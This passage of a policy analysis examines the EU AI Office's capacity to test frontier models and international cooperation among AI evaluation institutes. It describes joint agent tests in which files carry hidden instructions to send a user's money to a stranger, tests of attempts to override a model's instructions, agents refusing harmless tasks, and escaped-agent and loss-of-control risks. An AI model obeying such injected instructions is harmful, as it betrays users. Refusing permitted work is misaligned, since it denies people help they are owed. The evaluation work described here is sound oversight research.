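The Commission can also appoint panel members to test models, but most of them have academic jobs. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to particular pieces of work, but a professor might not be able to spend several weeks in Brussels at short notice.

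Panel members' independence could also be a problem. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members can't be employees or contractors of a model provider while serving, and that their declarations of interest are public. That rule covers a member's own ties, but an employer's ties can matter as much. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, a private group that tests developers' models. If Apollo had a recent contract with a company under investigation, the Commission would have to consider this before appointing him to test that company's model.

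Abate's position is also a little unusual, because the Commission still listed him as a panel member in early November, after he had become the AI Office's adviser. He therefore belongs to an independent panel that is supposed to warn the office, while also helping the office decide how to respond. One member out of 60 can't control the panel, but he could easily avoid the overlap by giving up his seat.

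### Buying in testers

The office's largest known purchase of outside expertise is a tender from 2025 worth €9.08 million, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. The Commission divided it into six lots:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
2. cyber-attacks
3. loss of control
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes
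6. software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents

Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the contractors on the first five lots do similar work. They hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could happen and decide what level of risk is too high. Then they build new tests that only the Commission can use and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also brief the office on new models and incidents and, when it asks, carry out more difficult studies, such as red-teaming or experiments that measure how much a model helps people.

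The private tests are probably the most valuable part, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen.

At least two winning groups have announced their contracts. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the first lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, where Touzet works. Three subcontractors will help with threat models, weapons expertise and test engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

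The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Algorithm Audit. The work started in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028.

The funding is modest. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. IFP's figure of $350,000 for an American specialist is about €304,000 at an illustrative rate of $1.15 to the euro, so each lot would pay for fewer than two such specialists. FAR.AI's lot has to support six organisations. European salaries are often lower and the lots may not be equal, but the funding is clearly enough only for a set of good tests, not for a permanent testing team on each risk.

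The tender notice refers to Article 92, so the contractors could also carry out a formal evaluation. But these contracts began before the Commission adopted its conditions for independent experts in July 2026, so the Commission would have to check whether each contractor meets them. A contractor that also works for a developer might not meet them.

Some contractors already work for other governments. SecureBio won an earlier contract from the American centre to develop biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). The Commission can benefit from what the group learned there, but both governments could overlook the same danger because the same people designed their tests.

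The Commission does not seem to have published a call for independent experts yet. The scientific panel is the closest thing to a standing list of experts, so the Commission should publish a call before it urgently needs a tester. A list could include specialists who know how to break into a network or retrain a model but have no interest in advising on policy.

### The Commission's scientists and Europe's computers

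The Joint Research Centre helps the AI Office with methods. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran the pool of experts who worked on classifying models. In February 2026, staff from the Centre and the AI Office published a paper in *Science* about how to get useful information from tests without making them too burdensome (Joint Research Centre, *New paper in Science*, 2026). The Commission can only demand access that suits an evaluation's purpose, so a company that thinks a test is excessive could challenge it in court. A published method would help the Commission defend the test.

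The centre's scientists already work for the Commission, so the Commission doesn't have to recruit them or check their contracts with developers in the same way. But their published AI work is mainly about how to classify and test models, and they may know how demanding a test should be without having the skill to run it.

Computing power is less of a problem for the AI Office than staffing. The office would need its own chips mainly to test open models privately, and the EU co-funds supercomputers with such chips, including JUPITER in Germany. But researchers across Europe share those machines, so they are poorly suited to secret test questions about weapons or a company's model weights unless the operators can isolate that material. The office's contractors can also provide cloud computing under the sixth lot, which would probably be quicker for most tests.

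### What member states can offer

Member states have specialists too. France's INESIA can draw on cybersecurity experts, computer scientists and a testing laboratory. Germany had no safety institute when it joined the 2024 network agreement, but its Federal Office for Information Security has experience testing computer systems for weaknesses. Spain's AESIA is a regulator that supervises AI under the Act, so its work differs from that of an institute that builds tests for frontier models.

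These national bodies cannot compel access to a general-purpose model themselves, because the Act lets only the Commission enforce its rules on such models. Their experts would have to work under a Commission decision. The Commission could hire them through procurement, as it did with TNO, or appoint suitable individuals as independent experts. It can also borrow national officials under its general secondment scheme, in which their own governments normally keep paying their salaries. This would avoid the EU's pay grades and could, for example, let a French specialist with security clearance spend a few months on one case.

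The hiring notice lists joint investigations with member states among the new recruits' tasks, and in the autumn Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies. Neither is a plan for who would test what. Agreeing on one in advance would help. One country could maintain cyber ranges, for instance, and another could specialise in biology, so that the AI Office didn't have to build every test itself.

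National governments may have little expertise to lend. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the Act, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to better-paid jobs. He also warned that governments might hesitate to act against AI companies they had invested in. This would be a particular concern if French officials tested a model from Mistral, a French company their government considers important to the economy. The Commission could reduce the problem by using testers from another country.

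### Could UK AISI test for the Commission?

UK AISI has more experience testing frontier models than any EU body, so the Commission has reason to want its help. The rules on independent experts focus on their skills, their ties to providers and their ability to protect confidential information. People and organisations from outside the EU already support the AI Office. Ten panel members come from outside the EU and its associated countries, and the FAR.AI group includes SecureBio and GovAI, a research organisation based in Britain. Abate and Ó hÉigeartaigh are EU nationals but work at British universities.

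A formal evaluation by UK AISI seems unlikely, though. Developers give the institute access because it can't punish them. If its staff tested a model for the Commission and their report led to a fine, developers might share less with the institute. The Commission could also see the institute as less independent because of its agreements with those companies. British ministers, who only recently regained access to new American models, would have to decide whether a European case was worth another dispute with Washington.

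This problem is worse for the American centre, whose instructions include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. A non-profit that doesn't rely on developers for access would have less to lose, but it might still need their cooperation for its other research. That is a reason for the EU to offer outside testers longer contracts.

UK AISI can help in less formal ways. The AI Office can use Inspect without permission, and British specialists could advise it on methods without testing a particular company's model. This could save the office months of work, though it wouldn't give the Commission a ready team.

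### The dispute over resources

Members of the European Parliament have criticised the Commission's pace as well as its capacity. Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He argued that the Commission's working methods don't suit technology that changes so quickly.

More staff would only partly answer Voss's criticism. The Commission took about a year to select its scientific panel, and it is filling jobs for 2027 from applications that closed in September 2026. If it hires faster but still takes months to approve each test, it will be late anyway. The AI Office would gain more from a prepared list of testers and a standard access decision it could adapt to each case.

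In the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, signatories including two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell say they want the EU to have the capacity to verify companies' claims about their test results and how much computing power they use. This is a sensible priority because both kinds of claim affect which duties apply and whether a company has met them. Checking computing power may take fewer people than a full safety test, since the office could compare a company's figure with its hardware records. The specialists in AI chips and infrastructure sought in the hiring notice could do this.

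The Commission responds that it is adding staff and has started to enforce the rules. An official told Soares that the office wants a "constructive dialogue" with companies while it monitors the market and listens to national regulators and citizens. Dialogue takes few resources and can fix simple problems. But the office still needs testers, because a company will take the dialogue more seriously if it thinks the office could test its model and discover a false answer.

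Touzet accepts that the office can't do everything and wants it to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Cyber risks could be a starting point, but she warns against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible "warning shot". SaferAI is one of the office's contractors, so it has a financial interest in the office's budget. But her advice to concentrate on a few companies would make sense for any regulator with so few staff.

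### What to test first

Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries, by contrast, that the Commission will be tempted to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She told it to consider the full range of risks instead of following headlines. In November the Advisory Forum elected her one of its two co-chairs, so she can now make this argument inside the EU system.

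She has a point about headlines. The summer's incidents got a lot of attention because AI agents broke into real organisations. A model that slowly manipulates its users, or gives worse advice to people from a minority group, might never cause an event that journalists can report. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights.

So far, the Commission has worked on more than security. In August, it asked more companies about copyright and training data than about safety, and it gave manipulation and sociotechnical risks their own lots in the tender. But these choices don't show how staff divide their time, because a letter about a missing training summary takes much less work than an inquiry into an escaped agent.

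Copyright and security cases mostly need different people. A lawyer can establish that a company has not published a summary, while a cyber test needs an engineer who can build a network and read thousands of commands. Moving the engineer to copyright work would help very little. The main trade-off is within the safety team, whose testers could study weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, manipulation or discrimination.

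That team can reasonably spend most of its time on cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, for the same reasons that favour UK AISI's narrow remit. But the AI Office has already hired the Technopolis group, which can test for other harms without taking anyone away from the cyber cases. If the office gave up testing for those other harms, it would save little money and have to rely on companies' own reports for some of the risks the Act covers.

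## How the institutes work together

If every government built its own tests, most would assign scarce specialists to work another institute had already done. Borrowing UK AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, would save another institute months of work. Developers are also reluctant to set up access for ten governments before each launch.

Institutes also cooperate to make their results comparable. If they use different methods, two different scores for one model might only mean that the testers chose different settings. Cooperation also lets countries that can't test frontier models alone use other institutes' tools and findings.

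Some repetition is still worthwhile because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. The institutes could sensibly share the tests and repeat the most important ones.

### The Network

The agreement governments reached in Seoul in May 2024 led to the formal launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The AI Office represents the Commission. Germany and Italy joined the Seoul agreement but are not separate members. India, which has its own institute, and China, whose open models are close behind the frontier, are not members either.

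The members set themselves four priorities: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and help for countries at all levels of development. They only "plan" to share research findings and national test results "as appropriate", so each institute decides what to pass on.

In the first week of December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year. The work probably changed less than the name, because the joint tests had focused on methods from the start. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name on 9 December and said Britain had become Network Coordinator. The role lets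 Britain shape the Network's work but gives it no authority over the other members.

The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. The guide is voluntary, but a small institute can adopt it much faster than it could write its own. The members plan to work on agents next.

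### The joint tests

The British and American institutes were working together before the Network's launch. In 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports that November and December. They ran separate, complementary tests, which saved work but left many scores without a second check.

The Network has published three exercises involving its wider membership.

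| Date | Leads | Models | Subject | Others that ran tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | A pilot on general knowledge, invented answers and several languages | None documented |
| February 2025 | Singapore, for the language tests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages | Australia and Japan |
| July 2025 | Singapore for leaks and fraud, UK for cyber | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open, in the leak and fraud tests | Agents, with the leak and fraud tasks in nine languages | Australia, France, South Korea and the AI Office |

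*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the models, and people who knew each language judged the answers.

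On average, the judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues don't say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though in the privacy tests the models did worse in English than in other languages. A developer that tests only in English, or only in translation, could therefore miss problems in the languages it leaves out.

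The report on the language tests lists nine participants, not including the US. Those tests were part of an exercise that also covered cybersecurity. Adan and colleagues count the US as a participant in that exercise and as absent only from the third one.

The third exercise tested models as agents that could call software tools. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of tweets to post that included a password.

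The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open one about 23%. An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, refusing a harmless request or misusing a tool. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out.

Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language once. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a sampling error of about ±8 percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little.

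Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole Network, but smaller groups have continued to run joint tests. In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, including employee onboarding and web navigation. Two institutes can agree on a design faster than ten, so smaller exercises may be a better way to keep up with new models.

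### Why the same test can give different scores

A literal translation can change what a prompt tests. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user was legal.

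Agents are harder to test in multiple languages because testers have to translate parts of the software too. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks the person up, the tool fails. Under the scoring rules for some harmless tasks, this failure could count as a failed safety test even though the agent did nothing dangerous.

Developers normally put their rules in a separate system prompt, which the model should obey ahead of the user. In the second exercise, when testers checked whether users could override instructions, they put the rules and the user's attack in one message, which made it less clear which instructions had priority. Safeguards were weakest in these tests, and the format may be part of the reason.

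South Korea's institute varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. It tried 11 values, ran the tasks five times at each, and found no significant difference in the average pass rate. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model, and the average can stay stable even when an agent passes a task on one run and fails it on the next.

Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests from the second exercise on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Singapore repeated its tests three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run.

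The largest documented differences came from replacing human judges with a language model. In the second exercise, the automated grader's results differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

When two automated graders scored agents' work, they disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Suppose the true pass rate is 40% and a grader is wrong on 30% of the tasks. If it wrongly passes all of them, it will report a pass rate of 70%. If its errors are split evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures, it will report 40%, which is correct only because the errors cancel out. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so testers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

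France's institute found a flaw in the instructions for the graders. Each grader had to decide whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew, and then judge what the agent had done. A grader that got the first answer wrong could easily get the second wrong too. The institute tried a version that covered only the agent's behaviour and whether its tools had worked.

Two institutes could make different but reasonable choices about test settings and grading, and so report different scores for the same model. A government might then mistake the difference for progress. The simplest remedy is for institutes to publish their settings and grading instructions with every score, and to have people check a sample of the grades in each language.

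### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Countries with the least capacity benefit less from joint tests than the membership list suggests. Adan and colleagues found that in every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff judged and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's did not run a model.

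This division saves money, but it leaves Kenya unable to show that it could repeat the test if a new model caused problems there. The published records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a different role. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the grading. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. That would cost little for an open model, since any institute can download it.

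### What the institutes can't share

The joint exercises mostly avoided confidential material. They used public datasets, and the second tested models that anyone could download. Tests of weapons knowledge on unreleased models are harder to share.

Some results are classified, so an institute can share them only with governments that have the right security arrangements. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details such as dangerous test questions and working jailbreaks. This is a good rule for what to publish, but what Britain should tell Kenya in private depends on trust between the two governments.

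Commercial secrecy also limits sharing, because a developer that shows a model to one institute hasn't agreed to show it to nine others. Governments can put their own country ahead of an existing partnership. The White House, for example, reportedly asked for new American models to be kept from UK AISI.

The AI Office joined the agent tests in 2025 as a scientific partner, but it is part of the European Commission, which can now fine the companies whose models the other institutes test. Staff from another institute might hesitate to mention a weakness in an unreleased model to officials who could open a case about it. Leaving the AI Office out would be worse, though, because the EU could then develop methods that nobody else used, and companies would face incompatible tests.

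### Passing results to the Commission

An institute generally can't give the Commission a developer's confidential results without the developer's permission. The institute received the results under a voluntary agreement, and the Network's promise to share "as appropriate" doesn't override the institute's duty to keep them secret. If the results are classified, the government concerned would also have to agree. An institute that shared them without permission would probably lose access to the developer's next model.

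The Commission can use anything an institute publishes. It can also demand information from the developer, which could include a report the developer received from an institute. The Commission couldn't get findings that the institute had kept from the developer this way, such as classified results, but it could get many of the private reports on safeguards.

It would therefore make sense for the Network to share methods and published results, and for the Commission to get evidence about particular companies directly from them. Making this an explicit rule would let the AI Office's staff take part in the Network without worrying other institutes.

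### The American position

The proposals of autumn 2026 go beyond cooperation between testers. The US had set out its objections before most of them appeared. Stan (2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*) reports that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

On 2 September, at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed an American text called the Carolina Principles. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes the principles as non-binding. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies, work closely with industry when vetting new technologies, and consider the cost of delaying useful products. The G20 leaders are due to consider the text in Miami in December.

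The principles leave room for the institutes, most of which aren't regulators. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that AI standards were one of six themes in the ministers' declaration, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight. Trump has been more dismissive than his officials, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

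### The Finnish–Norwegian initiative

Less than three weeks after the meeting in North Carolina, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for stronger international control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
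2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders initially signed the appeal for global oversight of frontier AI models, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. Five of the Network's ten members were missing: the US, the UK, France, Japan and South Korea. China was also missing. The appeal is not binding, sets no thresholds and doesn't create an agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

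Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, Stubb prefers a similar body within the UN, but told Politico that governments should keep their options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved.

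The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for some tasks than for others. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and seal equipment, but people can copy an AI model without leaving anything to count. AI inspectors would have more success monitoring large training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide. To find out what a finished model can do, they would need the same access as the existing institutes and the same kind of skilled testers, who are already scarce.

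AlgorithmWatch, a German digital rights group, thinks the initiative is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a treaty would take years and that the EU and the US could already act against developers under existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the delay, but governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate. The AI Act also doesn't cover models that developers keep out of Europe, and better enforcement wouldn't help Kenya or Singapore find out what those models can do.

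Uuk reports that Canada later suggested an international Technology Stability Board, which campaigners have asked EU leaders to support. At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). An incident-sharing system may be the easiest of these ideas to set up, because a government can warn others about an escaped agent without handing over a model.

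### The Manchester Compact

Britain didn't sign the Finnish–Norwegian appeal at its launch, but Støre said he hoped the British G20 presidency would take up the subject. The next day, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of that presidency. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" and announced a partnership with the US to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

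He named the plan on 30 November, the day the government published UK AISI's letter on AI that builds AI. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails, under which people could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts could check how developers manage the risks, and AI would serve the public good.

These guardrails overlap with the first two requests in the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, but Burnham did not propose a new institution. That omission makes his plan easier to reconcile with the Carolina Principles, which Britain endorsed in September, but it also leaves open who would check that countries kept their commitments.

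UK AISI's proposed standards are supposed to turn the guardrails into technical requirements, for discussion at the G20 meeting in Miami. They did not seem to be public in early December. Their value will depend on how detailed they are, because "independent experts can check" could mean six weeks with a version of the model without safeguards, or an afternoon with the public chatbot. If the standards specify the access, time and information that evaluators need, they could also help institutes negotiate with developers, even in countries that never sign the compact.

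Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. This could help governments without their own testers more than a new declaration would, but specialists who advise other countries have less time to test models. November's Budget included another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but the government has not published how much of it the institute will get.

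Burnham hopes G20 leaders will sign the compact at their Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. That is a long time to wait, given how fast models are improving. The G20 also works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or insist on wording so general that no company has to change anything. The Democrats' victory in Congress may not change this, because Congress doesn't negotiate for the US at the G20.

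A smaller group could start earlier if the Network's members agreed to use UK AISI's standards in their own tests. This wouldn't require a G20 treaty or a new body, and the American centre could join later.
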